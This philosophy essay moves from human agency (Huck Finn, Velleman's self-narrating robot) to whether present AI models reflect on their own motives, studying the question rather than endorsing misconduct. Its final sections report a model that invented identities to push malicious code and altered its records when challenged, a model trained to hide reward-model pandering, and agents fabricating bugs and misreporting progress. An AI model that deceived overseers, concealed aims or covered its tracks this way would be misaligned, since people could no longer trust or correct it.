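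When the woman outside the bar wonders whether to smoke, she recalls her doctor's advice because it is relevant, and she may stop thinking because her friends are waiting. She does both of these things for reasons, and she can do them badly. There can also be good reasons not to deliberate, as when a paramedic is treating a bleeding patient. If doing something for a reason always required earlier deliberation, the woman would have to deliberate about whether to recall the advice, and before that about whether to deliberate about it, and she could never start.

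Arpaly and Schroeder argued that appealing instead to present or merely possible deliberation wouldn't help. If each act of deliberation required another at the same time, the woman would need infinitely many at once. If instead she recalls the advice for a reason because she *would* have approved of doing so had she deliberated, that imagined deliberation would also have to respond to reasons, so we would have to imagine her deliberating about that too. It is also unclear how deliberation that never happened could explain why she recalled the advice.

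They concluded that people must have some way of responding to reasons that is neither deliberate nor voluntary, and that deliberation depends on it. Deliberating is about as clear a case of acting for reasons as we have. If people can deliberate without deliberating first, anyone who insists that all other actions need prior thought has to give some argument that people can't catch a bus for a reason without deliberating first.

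Velleman can accept all this, because the governing motive he proposes leads people to review their motives, and nobody has to decide to have it. The argument is a stronger objection to the view that a motive becomes a reason only once a person has stepped back and approved of it, because stepping back is itself something people do for reasons.

### Huckleberry Finn

Arpaly went further, claiming that people can act for good reasons while believing that they are doing wrong. Her best-known example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, a white boy travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck learned at home that helping Jim amounts to robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and he has never doubted it. He sets out in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he lies and lets them think there is smallpox on the raft. Afterwards he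 feels that he has failed to do right.

On Arpaly's reading, Huck has spent weeks noticing things about Jim that show Jim is a person just like him. He has never deliberated about them or drawn that conclusion, but they are why he can't go through with his plan. She and Schroeder called this inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement, and in the inverse case the judgement is bad and the action good. She thinks Huck deserves praise.

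Others disagree about what Huck shows. *Huck Finn, Aristotle, and Anti-Intellectualism in Moral Psychology* (2012) argues that believing he should help Jim would have been praiseworthy, and that Huck isn't to blame for lacking this belief, but that being blameless doesn't make him praiseworthy. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) makes a case for moral incapacity instead. Huck does resemble the people Frankfurt describes, who believe they ought to do something and find, when the moment comes, that they can't. But even if Huck couldn't have turned Jim in, it matters why. He seems to deserve some credit if he lied because he had come to see Jim as a person, but he was mostly lucky if he would have lied for anyone who was good company.

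The example gives us reason to doubt premise 1 of the regress, that a motive is the agent's own only if he endorses it. Huck doesn't endorse his sympathy for Jim and takes it for a weakness, yet it seems at least as much his as the morality he picked up from his neighbours. This may be because his sympathy responds to a good reason, whereas the addict's craving responds to none. But we should be careful not to treat a motive as Huck's own merely because we like it. The man who ended a friendship out of unnoticed resentment may also have noticed many small things without thinking about them. If his friend really had been exploiting him for years, Arpaly's account suggests that he too may have acted for a good reason, which makes it harder to say that he took no part in what he did.

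*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a popular family of views that draw on such cases and hold people responsible for conduct that reveals their true values and cares, including those they have never endorsed or don't know about. The paper itself recommends that philosophers who base praise and blame on the quality of a person's will stop talking about real selves. That seems sensible in Huck's case, because we can praise the concern for Jim that moved him without deciding whether it is more truly his own than his belief that he was robbing Miss Watson.

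### Responding to a reason without judging it to be one

If Huck did act for a reason, he didn't think of it as one. Silverstein considers an argument that nobody can act for a reason without thinking of it as one. According to this argument, acting for a reason requires responding to it *as* a reason. Someone terrified of fire may bolt when the alarm sounds. The alarm is an excellent reason to leave, but it only triggers his fear, and he doesn't respond to it as a reason. The obvious way to respond to a reason as a reason is to take it to be one, so practical reasoning, which leads to acting for reasons, must present actions as justified.

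Silverstein rejects the conclusion because he can go on deliberating about what to do when he already knows what he has most reason to do. The woman outside the bar may be certain that she has most reason to go back inside and still wonder whether to go. She has already answered the question of justification, so she is wondering about something else. Calling this dithering rather than reasoning looks like a way to save the theory, because she may eventually come to a decision just as she would have if she had been less certain.

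One of the two premises must therefore be false. Kieran Setiya denies the first. He imagines a man who runs out of his burning house in his underwear, leaving his family upstairs. When someone reproaches him, the man agrees that the danger doesn't justify his running, but says it is why he is running. Setiya thinks that acting for a reason requires only the ability to explain oneself in this way, and that being guided by justifications is a separate ability. Silverstein objects that we blame the man for acting on a bad reason, which makes sense only if he can be sensitive to whether reasons are good or bad. If the two abilities are separate, Setiya can't fully explain why every creature we know that acts for reasons is open to this kind of criticism.

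So Silverstein prefers to deny the second premise. Velleman said that a person can respond to the justifying force of a consideration without thinking of it in those terms, and Silverstein compares this to having thoughts about Superman while knowing him only as Clark Kent. Thoughts about Clark Kent are thoughts about Superman only because the two are the same man. Velleman held that people respond to whether a consideration would make their action intelligible, so he has to prove that this is the same thing as its justifying force. If the two merely went together, someone could respond to one without responding to the other.

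Silverstein's standard is hard for Huck to meet. Seeing that Jim is a person means being sensitive to a fact that *is* a reason, but Silverstein requires sensitivity to its force as a reason. To show that Huck was sensitive to that force too, Arpaly would need to say what it consists in.

She might say instead that good reasons can move people directly, without their having any attitude to the force of those reasons. Silverstein attributes this view to Smith and Dreier, among others, and objects that it can't explain acting for a bad reason, because a bad reason has no justifying force that could influence anybody. A defender of the capacity view might reply that people can exercise one rational capacity while failing to exercise another. The man in his underwear exercised one when he connected his wish to be safe with his belief about the door, but failed to exercise another when the thought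 of his family didn't move him. On this description, his action is partly a success and partly a failure of reason, and we can explain why he left the house without appealing to an illusory force.

### What self-government adds

A philosopher who thinks self-government requires endorsement can grant nearly all of this and say that it explains only action. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, compares a cat with a child. A hungry cat stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog, gives up and lies down in the sun to wait. A child reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, thinks it would be wrong to take it because it is her friend's, and decides to leave it. The cat adapts its behavior to its situation at least as well as the child does. But O'Brien supposes it can't treat the dog as a reason to retreat, compare options or think that it is making a mistake. She suggests that we can still count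 both as intentional agents, and use the child's further abilities to define a narrower group of agents.

Self-government would belong to that narrower group. Huck is much closer to the child than to the cat, since he deliberates at length and feels guilty. But on the raft his deliberation doesn't govern what he does. He couldn't have defended helping Jim to anyone who asked, or used what he had noticed to reconsider the rest of what he had learned about slavery. A person who endorses his motives can do both, and can also make plans that depend on those motives, as the woman outside the bar does when she decides to stay off cigarettes.

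This reply gives up premise 1 for action in general and keeps it for self-government. Arpaly and Schroeder's argument still applies to self-government, because people endorse their motives by thinking about them, and this thinking relies on responses that nobody has endorsed. Katsafanas's point about reflection adds to the difficulty, since a craving may influence those responses too. The defender of endorsement can still claim that some people check and correct more of what moves them than others do. Huck decides against such checking after lying to the slave hunters. He works out that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and resolves that from now on he will do whatever comes handiest at the time. That makes him sound like one of Frankfurt's wantons. Acting this way had worked out well for Jim that night, but Jim would have been unwise to rely on it.

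## Velleman's argument that a self-narrating robot could decide for reasons

In *The Self as Narrator*, Velleman argued that a robot would decide for reasons if it said what it was going to do and then did it partly because it had said so. This would also make the robot easier to rely on than Huck Finn, who resolved to do whatever came handiest, so Jim could never know in advance what Huck would do.

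### Dennett's robot

Velleman took the robot from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) first imagined a novel-writing computer that, when its designers switch it on, prints a story beginning "Call me Gilbert." He stipulated that the machine isn't conscious and doesn't think. So Gilbert, the narrator, is a fictional character that no real self invented.

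Dennett then imagined giving the computer wheels and a camera. It still produces the story of Gilbert, but the story now matches what happens to the robot. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon reports being hit by somebody who looks like you. If the robot gets stuck in a closet, it calls for help, and whoever lets it out gets a thank-you note from Gilbert. Dennett held that we can still say the computer knows nothing about the world and doesn't even know that it is creating a character.

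Dennett thought people are in much the same position. Our brains produce a story about a single person who is in charge, and we mistakenly look for that person inside the head. This is like looking for a chair's centre of gravity among its atoms. The centre of gravity helps us predict when the chair will tip over, but it is an abstraction, not one of the chair's parts. Dennett didn't conclude that selves are illusions, and in *Artifactual selves* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, he compared them to the Equator. But he denied that anything in the brain is in overall control. Similarly, a termite colony builds mounds and raids other colonies, although no termite has a plan for the colony.

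### Making the story come true

Velleman agreed that we invent the characters in our life stories, but thought we really are those characters. He argued for this by adding to the robot's abilities.

In Dennett's version, the robot's story follows its behaviour. But a robot clever enough to thank people for letting it out of the closet should also be clever enough to tell them beforehand that it is going in, and to ask them not to lock the door. It then has to go where it said it would, because if it got stuck somewhere else, people would look for it in the wrong place. So it needs to keep its behaviour consistent with its story, as well as adjust its story to fit its behaviour.

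Velleman thought Dennett had already assumed something like this about people with multiple personalities. Dennett compared one famous patient, Sybil, to a novel-writing machine that invented new selves with her therapist's encouragement. But such patients reportedly change their walk and handwriting along with their story. If the brain were only a collection of subsystems each doing its own job, one could make Sybil walk like one character while another told a different character's story. Velleman concluded that whatever controls her speech must respond to her movements, and vice versa. Dennett could accept that, since termites also respond to one another. Velleman therefore needed more than coordination to show that the robot has a central controller.

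He next pointed out that the robot's story can include the effects of telling it. When the robot says "I'm going into the closet", it may only be reporting where it was going anyway. But if it goes partly because it said so, an accurate story will include that. People often talk this way. Someone pottering around her office at the end of the day says "I'm going home" to get herself to leave.

Now suppose that the robot's batteries are running down. One subroutine, a part of its program with a single task, pushes it toward the supply closet to get new ones. Another pushes it toward the library to get a book that a professor wants. A narrative module, the part of the program that composes the story, keeps track of both. The module's disposition to make the story come true is too weak to move the robot by itself, but it can strengthen one subroutine enough to prevail over the other, much as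 a governing motive adds its force to one of a person's desires. If the competition is close, the robot will go to whichever place it says it is going. If its batteries are almost flat, it will go to the closet whatever it says.

When the competition is close, either statement would be true if the robot made it, so the facts don't yet settle which one it must make to be right. Velleman wrote that the module can therefore "literally decide", and he thought this gave the robot as much free will as a human being. This freedom is modest, because the robot's program and circumstances may still determine which statement it makes. Someone who thinks a free agent could have acted differently given exactly the same past will deny that the robot is free, but may have to deny that people are too.

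The module chooses the continuation of the story that makes the most sense. Suppose someone has locked the robot in a closet, and a subroutine labelled "fear" has begun to search for ways out. The robot reports that it is getting frightened. "I'm breaking down the door" then continues the story better than "I think I'll back up my hard disk". If two continuations make equally good sense, the module can add details about the robot's surroundings or inner states until one makes better sense. These details are reasons in Velleman's sense, so he concluded that the module decides for reasons when it writes in the action with the best rationale.

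So for Velleman the self is the part of the system that tells the story, whereas for Dennett it was the character in the story. The story describes Gilbert as an agent who decides what to do. The story is invented, but it is also true because the robot now does decide what to do.

### The charge of circularity

Velleman's account would be circular in the robot's case too if an action could make sense only because the robot had good reason to take it.

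Velleman replied that an action can make sense in a more basic way, by having a cause. The robot knows that one of its subroutines will control whatever it does. It can therefore look for the action that those subroutines would give the most satisfying causal explanation for, just as people look for an action that their desires and beliefs would explain. Once the robot does this, its story can also make sense by portraying an agent that does what makes sense.

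This avoids the circle, but we need to know when one causal explanation is more satisfying than another. If the more satisfying explanation always cites the stronger subroutine, the module will back the subroutine that would have won anyway, so its support will never change what the robot does. To change the outcome, the module must take account of something else, such as the robot's promise this morning that the professor would get her book. Velleman can allow for that, because the promise is part of the story. But he left the nature of narrative coherence for another occasion, so he didn't explain how much a promise should count against a stronger demand for batteries.

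### What a system would need

Velleman's argument doesn't depend on closets or libraries. We can turn it into a list of conditions that any system would have to meet:

1. It has motives, or states that work like motives, which can favour different actions.
2. It has a model of those motives.
3. It assesses its options in light of that model.
4. Its assessment affects what it does.
5. It represents that effect.

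Dennett's original robot fails the fourth condition because its story only records what has happened. A robot that met the first four conditions but not the fifth would decide to go to the library and go there, but it would mistake its decision for a forecast. Even if its forecasts always came true, it would not realize that it was making them come true.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a broader list of seven capacities: representing the world and oneself, having goals, assigning expected values to actions, choosing between them, planning, learning from mistakes, and doing all this more or less independently. They think even a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust has some agency. A system could have all seven capacities without representing how its assessments affect its behaviour, and Velleman's robot could meet his conditions without ever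 learning anything. Chai and Railton are describing what makes a system good at solving problems, and they list self-reflection and regulating oneself by norms among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents.

The experiments leave it doubtful that people have the motive Velleman needs. Designers could still give a robot that motive, as a disposition to keep its story coherent and true. It is still unclear whether the disposition would let the robot decide for reasons.

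### Where the regress stops in the robot

The demand for batteries counts as the robot's own when the narrative module backs it. Nothing backs the module's own disposition, but Velleman can say that nothing needs to, because the module does all the reviewing. If the robot considers whether to stop telling its story and says "I'm going to stop", it will stop partly to make this true.

However, any machine has some process that no other process in it reviews. A thermostat has one, and we don't say that the thermostat identifies with it. So the absence of a module that reviews the robot's storytelling isn't enough to show that the robot identifies with it. Suppose the designers added a supervisor that checks whether the storytelling is interfering with the robot's work and can switch it off. The system could then reject its own disposition to tell a coherent story. Velleman could reply that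 the supervisor has taken over the role of the self. That seems reasonable, but it means that the regress stops at whatever does the final assessing, which needn't be a storyteller.

Ward (2019), in *Moving Stories*, gives another reason to doubt that the drive towards a good story is the motive that nobody can disown. He explains that Velleman first treated narrative coherence as a friendlier name for what Ward calls causal-psychological coherence, which an action has when it fits the agent's beliefs, desires and plans. Velleman later decided that the two were different, and by 2009 he thought that people could, to some extent, do without the drive towards a good story. Someone who can do without that drive can presumably also step back from it. The regress would then have to stop at the robot's interest in explaining itself, whether or not the explanation makes a good story.

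### What Velleman left out

Velleman thought that claiming to be a self involves claiming both to have experiences and to control what one does. He set consciousness aside and argued only that the robot is in control, so at most part of Gilbert's story has come true. When the robot says that it is frightened, it is naming a subroutine, and the argument doesn't show that it feels anything.

Menary (2008), in *Embodied Narratives*, objects that narrative accounts of the self leave out the person the stories are about. When he describes how a cricket ball hit his arm, his story is about someone who felt pain, and a collection of stories can't feel pain. He thinks a self is first a living body with experiences, which learns to tell stories later, as children do. This is a good objection to treating the self as nothing but a character. But Velleman used the name "Gilbert" for the whole robot,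 not for its narrative module, so the robot's story is about a physical thing, which a baseball bat can hit whether or not the robot says so. The robot may not feel the blow, but we would need a further argument to show that this prevents it from deciding anything.

Menary also points out that an experienced driver changes gear without following a story about changing gear. This is awkward for Velleman, who thought that self-narration shapes even actions as small as scratching an itch. But the example shows at most that people do many things without narrating them.

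Baker argued that machines can't be agents. As *Machine Intentions* sets out her argument, an agent must be able to form intentions, forming them requires an irreducible first-person perspective, and machines lack one. Velleman's robot does have something that works like a first-person perspective. A statement in its module that some robot was heading for the library would move it only if the module connected that statement with the robot's own wheels. Baker could reply that this connection falls short of a real first-person perspective. But she concludes that machines can't be agents even in principle, so she has to show that no machine could have such a perspective.

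A different worry is that nothing matters to the robot. *Desire homuncularism*, an abstract for a conference talk, takes up a suggestion from late in Dennett's career that a genuine mind needs parts that care about something in a simpler way. It compares a company, which still aims at profit after replacing an employee, with a volunteer club, whose goals change with its members because they come from what the members want. Velleman's robot is a little like the club, since replacing one of its subroutines would change what it tries to do, but the subroutines don't seem to want anything. The robot fetches batteries, yet if they ran out it would stand in the corridor until somebody put in new ones. A machine could still meet the requirement in principle, because the requirement is about how a system works.

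### Deciding without feeling

In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that an agent could govern itself without any feelings. He imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, makes reasonably accurate judgements about what is good or what she ought to do, and acts on them. She is well informed, and nobody has manipulated her in a way that would undermine her autonomy. Mogensen thinks this is enough to make her autonomous, and nothing in the description requires her to have emotions or moods or to feel pleasure or pain.

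He defends this with an example from Warren Quinn. A man is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off, but he doesn't enjoy it and doesn't think any good will come of it. His disposition may explain what he does without making it sensible. Some philosophers think the man lacks a feeling, while Quinn thought he lacks a belief that he is bringing about something good. Mogensen holds that either would make the action sensible. Artemis has beliefs of this kind, so she can act sensibly without feeling anything.

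If Mogensen is right, a robot doesn't need feelings to decide for reasons. But his argument makes a stronger case for Artemis than for Gilbert. The subroutine that sends Gilbert for batteries is much like the disposition to turn on radios. The narrative module adds a judgement that going to the closet would make sense, given the subroutine. But the man with the radios could make that judgement too. He knows what he is like and would expect himself to turn on another radio, even though it isn't a sensible thing to do.

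Gilbert's history may also count against it. Mogensen suggests that Artemis may need to be free of values that she can't shed and that she acquired in a way that bypassed her control over her own mind. Gilbert acquired its disposition to tell a coherent story in that way, since its engineers installed it. Velleman could answer that people didn't choose their wish to understand themselves either. That is a fair reply, but it means the condition can rule out only particular values, not the disposition an agent uses to assess them.

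An agent without feelings might still be conscious, and Mogensen is less sure that Artemis could do without consciousness. According to some theories, a state is conscious if it is available throughout the mind, or if the mind has a higher-order state about it. Self-government may require both, so a robot that met Velleman's conditions might turn out to be conscious. Mogensen also considers whether rational belief depends on experience. People with blindsight can detect objects they have no experience of seeing, but they don't seem justified in believing the objects are there. An unconscious robot with a camera might be in the same position.

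He thinks the question matters because interfering with an autonomous agent can wrong it even if nothing can benefit or harm it. He finds it hard to believe that we could permissibly kill any number of beings like Artemis just to give a hamster a treat. But he doesn't claim that every possible autonomous agent has moral standing, and he leaves open whether one without consciousness would.

### A good story and a good reason

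Ward describes Velleman's later view that a story gives us understanding by arousing an emotion and then resolving it. A robot without feelings couldn't understand its life this way, though it might learn which endings people find satisfying. The view also helps show how an action can suit a story without there being a good reason for it. Velleman used it to explain why people keep spending money on failing projects. Similarly, a doctoral student may continue a dissertation because abandoning it would leave the years spent on it without a resolution. Velleman counted caring about this as part of human rationality, and sometimes it may be. But if the professor cancels her request when Gilbert has nearly reached the library, collecting the book would serve no purpose, even though it would give the story a satisfying ending.

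Looking for the best causal explanation doesn't solve the problem. A subroutine for ramming anyone in Gilbert's way would explain why it rammed a student just as well as the irritable man's temper explains why he shouted at the waiter. Artemis would see that she had good reason not to hurt the student, but Gilbert would see this only if its engineers had added a sensitivity to good reasons. Ward remarks that a general drive to act reasonably isn't something engineers have "lying around in their workshops". They would first have to decide what the robot should count as a good reason.

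## Whether present AI systems are governed by their own assessments

Engineers deliberately gave Velleman's imaginary robot its narrative module. Today's most capable AI systems rely on language models, which learn to predict text and are then trained further with rewards for some answers over others. Nobody writes motives or standards into them line by line, so researchers must find out by experiment what the training has produced. To meet Velleman's conditions, a system would need to assess its options in light of its own motives, act on that assessment, and represent that it does so.

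### Motives without reflection

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief and desire allow language agents to have both. A language agent is a program that uses a language model to write goals and plans in ordinary sentences and then act on them. Some philosophers think that believing something means having a sentence in an inner language that plays the right part in one's thinking. Language agents have such sentences, in English. The paper accepts that a philosopher who ties belief more closely to how human minds are organised may disagree.

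Barandiaran and Almendros go further and conclude that current language models aren't agents at all. Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that, on their view, an agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings, get its norms from what it needs to keep existing, and actively regulate its dealings with the world. A cat does all this, but a language model has no body to keep alive. If they are right, Velleman's robot isn't an agent either. But many norms that people govern themselves by, such as keeping a promise to a dead friend, have little to do with staying alive, and it is hard to see why a system would need norms based on survival in order to have norms like these.

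Even a system with beliefs and desires might be what Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature that never asks which of its desires to act on. Fourie mentions a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented several identities and tried to talk a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. That took planning, but Frankfurt allowed that a wanton could plan well.

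The 2024 report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* distinguishes three kinds of agency. Intentional agency is roughly the ability to act on beliefs and desires. Reflective agency adds the ability to endorse or reject those beliefs and desires, and rational agency adds the ability to assess whether they are justified.

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Francis Rhys Ward (2025) divided self-awareness into four abilities: knowing facts about oneself, knowing that those facts apply to oneself, learning about one's own states by introspection, and reflecting on one's aims and getting oneself to change them. He found some evidence that AI systems have the first three. In one study he cited, models trained to make risky choices could describe this tendency, although their training data contained no description of it. Ward connected the fourth ability with Frankfurt's second-order volitions. He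 knew of no work that evaluated it and thought it unclear whether any system had it.

Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is an individual moral agent, because the threshold is so high. His typology separates moral from legal agency, individual from collective, and human from non-human. The law could therefore treat an AI system as an agent, much as it treats a company, before anyone settles whether the system has the inner motives relevant to morality. This might help a court, but it leaves open whether any system reflects on its motives.

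### What a model reports and what moves it

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds to a long list of numbers that it passes to the next. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of this activity that a model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change there would alter the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later on, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. For each word in the model's vocabulary, this gave them a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word at some point. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives it averages. Only about 25 of these patterns are meaningfully active at any moment, and they make up at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

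They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a test of introspection, they told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activity and asked it to report anything it detected. When they planted the pattern for "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it mentioned lightning only when it reached the point of naming the thought. Across 100 concepts, it named the planted one in most trials. When they planted nothing but began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely answer was "elephant". Nobody had planted that word, but it had been active while the model was reading the question, so the answer wasn't a pure invention.

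The same patterns affect reasoning that the model doesn't write down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, and the pattern for "spider" was active even though the word appeared nowhere. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, replacements like this produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

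One example comes closer to choosing an action. The model read a record of choices between A and B that ended with A. It was told that the latest result had made it happy or sad, and was asked to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. Patterns for words such as "repeat" were active after the happy result, and patterns for words such as "switch" after the sad one. When the researchers swapped these patterns, the choice flipped in both cases. So something like a verdict about what to do was present before the choice and determined it. But the only motive involved was one that the researchers had assigned to the model in a sentence.

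What a model reports can also differ from what guides its behavior. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" in its activity with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The results were much the same for eight passages. The part of the model's activity that controlled its account of the language was different from the parts that controlled how it wrote.

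That experiment concerned a fact about a text, but there is some reason to doubt that a model's account of its own motives is more reliable. Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that an earlier team had trained to pander to supposed biases in the programs that score its answers, and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" were active in the model at the start of its answers, even when it was asked what 17 times 23 is, but were never active in a version without the hidden aim. Because the earlier team had taught the model to conceal its aim, the example shows only that a model can have an aim it doesn't report, not how often ordinary training produces one.

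### Reasons that come after the answer

The reasons a model gives for an answer may have produced the answer or may merely accompany it. In one of the experiments, the reasons could not have produced the answer, because the researchers had chosen it themselves.

The researchers first asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes where there is no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. Where it clearly preferred one, they wrote the start of its reply for it, committing it to the other. In 88% of cases the model then argued for the option it had previously rejected. In 11% it stopped, and in the one remaining case it backtracked and said it had no preferences. But when they made it start with a false statement, such as a wrong capital city, or with a choice that plainly didn't suit the person it was describing, it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time.

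The people whom Festinger and Carlsmith paid a dollar to make a claim also came round to it. Their change of opinion seems to have been real, whereas the model showed signs of a conflict that its text didn't mention. Immediately after the unwanted commitment, the pattern for the word "BUT" was strongly active. It was much weaker in the version of the model not yet trained as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues describe this activity as an internal objection that the model does not express.

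The model in this experiment had no chance to reason before answering. A model that writes out its reasoning first can use what it has written, but the question about the spider shows that an answer can also depend on steps that appear nowhere in the text. So written reasons may contribute to an answer and still leave out part of what determined it.

In another test, of the model's control over its own activity, the researchers told it to copy a sentence without thinking about a named thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern for the thing was active anyway in nearly every trial. The pattern for some word beginning with "fail" was also active in 93% of trials, and the pattern for "damn" in 82%. Before the model was trained as an assistant, these figures were 17% and 30%. None of these words appeared when the model was told to think about the thing. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively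 call this a trace of the model appraising its own thinking, but they admit that the instruction might produce the words whether or not the model fails to follow it.

They don't compare their results with Frankfurt's theory, but these two tests come nearer to the self-reflection Ward was looking for than anything he described in 2025, though they still fall well short of it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants not to be moved by his craving. The "BUT" shows at most a clash between what the model favours and what it is saying, which a wanton can have too. The lens also lists which words are active without showing how they fit together, so we can't tell whether the model represents the objection as its own. And the model still argued for the other side in 88% of cases, so if it was making an assessment, that assessment wasn't governing what it said.

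### Training a model to reflect

In another experiment, what a model would say on reflection did affect its behavior. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through ten thousand tasks with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They then trained it to answer with a few paragraphs of reflection that drew on Anthropic's principles for Claude. They trained it only on these answers, not on carrying out the tasks, and they never asked it to reflect in later tests.

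In the first test, the model took over from an agent that had failed to find a bug in some software and had created one by editing the code. The model then had to write a short progress report. Its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 means admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting it as real. In a second test, the model played professional roles that came with a hidden instruction to deceive, and its score for deception fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

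To test whether the new patterns caused the improvement, the researchers suppressed 176 of them for words about ethics and reflection, and the score on the first test went back up to 0.22. Suppressing 63 such patterns in the second test raised the score to 0.23, but it also worsened the score of the model without the reflection training, from 0.38 to 0.48, so it is less clear how much of the improvement on that test the new patterns explain.

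This resembles the schoolchildren who littered less after being told repeatedly that they were tidy. It also fits Velleman's idea that a system's account of itself can shape its conduct. But the model wrote no account of itself during the tests. A simpler explanation is that training may have made considerations of honesty more active, and that these influenced the reports directly, much as Huck Finn's sense of Jim as a person kept him from turning Jim in. To show that the model was assessing its own motives, we would need evidence that it represented an inclination to hide the fabrication and rejected that inclination. A list of active words such as "honestly" and "truth" isn't enough, because the same words could be active if the model were only more inclined to tell the truth.

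All these experiments come from a company studying its own models. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is an outside commentary on them by two neuroscientists, but it grew out of several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. During those discussions, the company was still revising its report, partly in response to the neuroscientists' questions. The exchange may have improved the report, but the commentary doesn't independently replicate the experiments.

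### A constitution of rational deliberation

Developers sometimes train a model on a constitution, a written list of principles for its answers. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) compared four of them. One, based on Aristotle's ethics, tells the assistant to "govern all outputs by rational deliberation aimed at excellent judgment", to treat instructions as things to evaluate, and to resist being shaped by reward signals. It adds that acting without deliberation is mechanical. The second sets out duty-based ethics, and the third sets out consequentialism, the view that only the results of actions matter morally. The fourth describes a subordinate assistant that leaves ultimate ends to human beings.

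The researchers first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to be helpful without regard to safety. It then gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 dangerous requests. Hermes 3, a much larger model, used one constitution to criticise and rewrite answers to other dangerous requests. The researchers then trained a copy of the small model on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones, and repeated the process for each constitution. They tested the copies on the 240 requests and asked them whether they would say each of 360 statements about ethics. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies.

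| Constitution | Harmful answers after training | Agreement with its own outlook before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue and deliberation | 4.4% | 93% | 90% |
| Duty | 6.3% | 63% | 63% |
| Consequentialism | 7.8% | 61% | 82% |
| Subordination | 15.8% | 56.7% | 33.3% |

The constitution that demands deliberation produced the safest model, and its effect spread beyond the training examples. A copy whose safety examples all concerned harassment gave harmful answers to 22.0% of the requests, and a copy whose examples all concerned other illegal acts did so for 9.5%. But with only the harassment examples, the consequentialist constitution produced slightly fewer harmful answers (18.5%), so putting deliberation first doesn't seem to have a general advantage.

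The agreement figures need careful interpretation. The duty-based model agreed with duty-based statements no more than before, but its agreement with consequentialist ones fell from 61% to 16%. The subordinate model mostly hedged, and explicitly disagreed with only 5% of statements favouring deference to authority. The virtue model had little room to agree more than the original did. Its clearest change was a fall in its endorsement of deference from 56.7% to 45%, a difference of seven statements out of sixty.

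Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that the training brought out distinct ethical characters, but they don't claim that any of the models deliberates. Their method gives some reason to doubt that the models do. Hermes 3 did the criticising, and the small model was trained only on the requests and finished answers. It learned what an assistant that had deliberated would say, which a person could also learn by memorising a good judge's verdicts. When a user asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, all four constitutions led to a refusal, but the refusal cited bad outcomes under the consequentialist constitution and human authority under the subordinate one. A model trained on such answers can give a reason for refusing that played no part in the refusal.

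No model could follow the first article exactly. If acting without deliberation is always mechanical, then deliberating without having deliberated first is mechanical too, and so on, which is Arpaly and Schroeder's regress.

### Endorsement made by training

These results also show how easily training can change a model's stated beliefs. The copies all came from one model, which agreed with 63% of the duty-based statements. After training, the consequentialist copy agreed with 13%, and the duty-based copy trained only on harassment examples agreed with 96%. Each copy's training used about a thousand examples, none of which included a question about ethical theories.

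Anthropic trains Claude on its own constitution, a much longer document that sets out the character and values it wants the model to have. Anthropic says that Claude itself uses the document to write training data and to rank possible responses, which can then be used to train later versions. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany complains that the constitution gives little context on how it is used in training.

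Anthropic has also asked its models whether they endorse the document. It gave four models the full text and asked each of them 25 times, according to an outside summary (also titled *Claude's Constitution*) of its report on Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview said yes in its opening sentence every time. Opus 4.6 also endorsed the document consistently, after working through some tensions. Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of its answers and Haiku 4.5 in 16%. In every answer, Mythos Preview raised the problem that something like this document had presumably shaped the model now judging it, and in one it asked, "How much can my 'yes' mean?"

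How much we learn from a model's endorsement of the document depends on how likely the model would have been to endorse it if its values were flawed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an even chance that training has given a model the values its developers intended. Suppose also that it would endorse the document 98% of the time if it has those values and 95% of the time if it has subtly worse ones, because training teaches the endorsement either way. If the model endorses the document, the chance that its values are as intended rises from 50% to just under 51%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 29%. So when training strongly encourages agreement, disagreement is much stronger evidence, although it wouldn't show whether the fault lay in the model or in the document.

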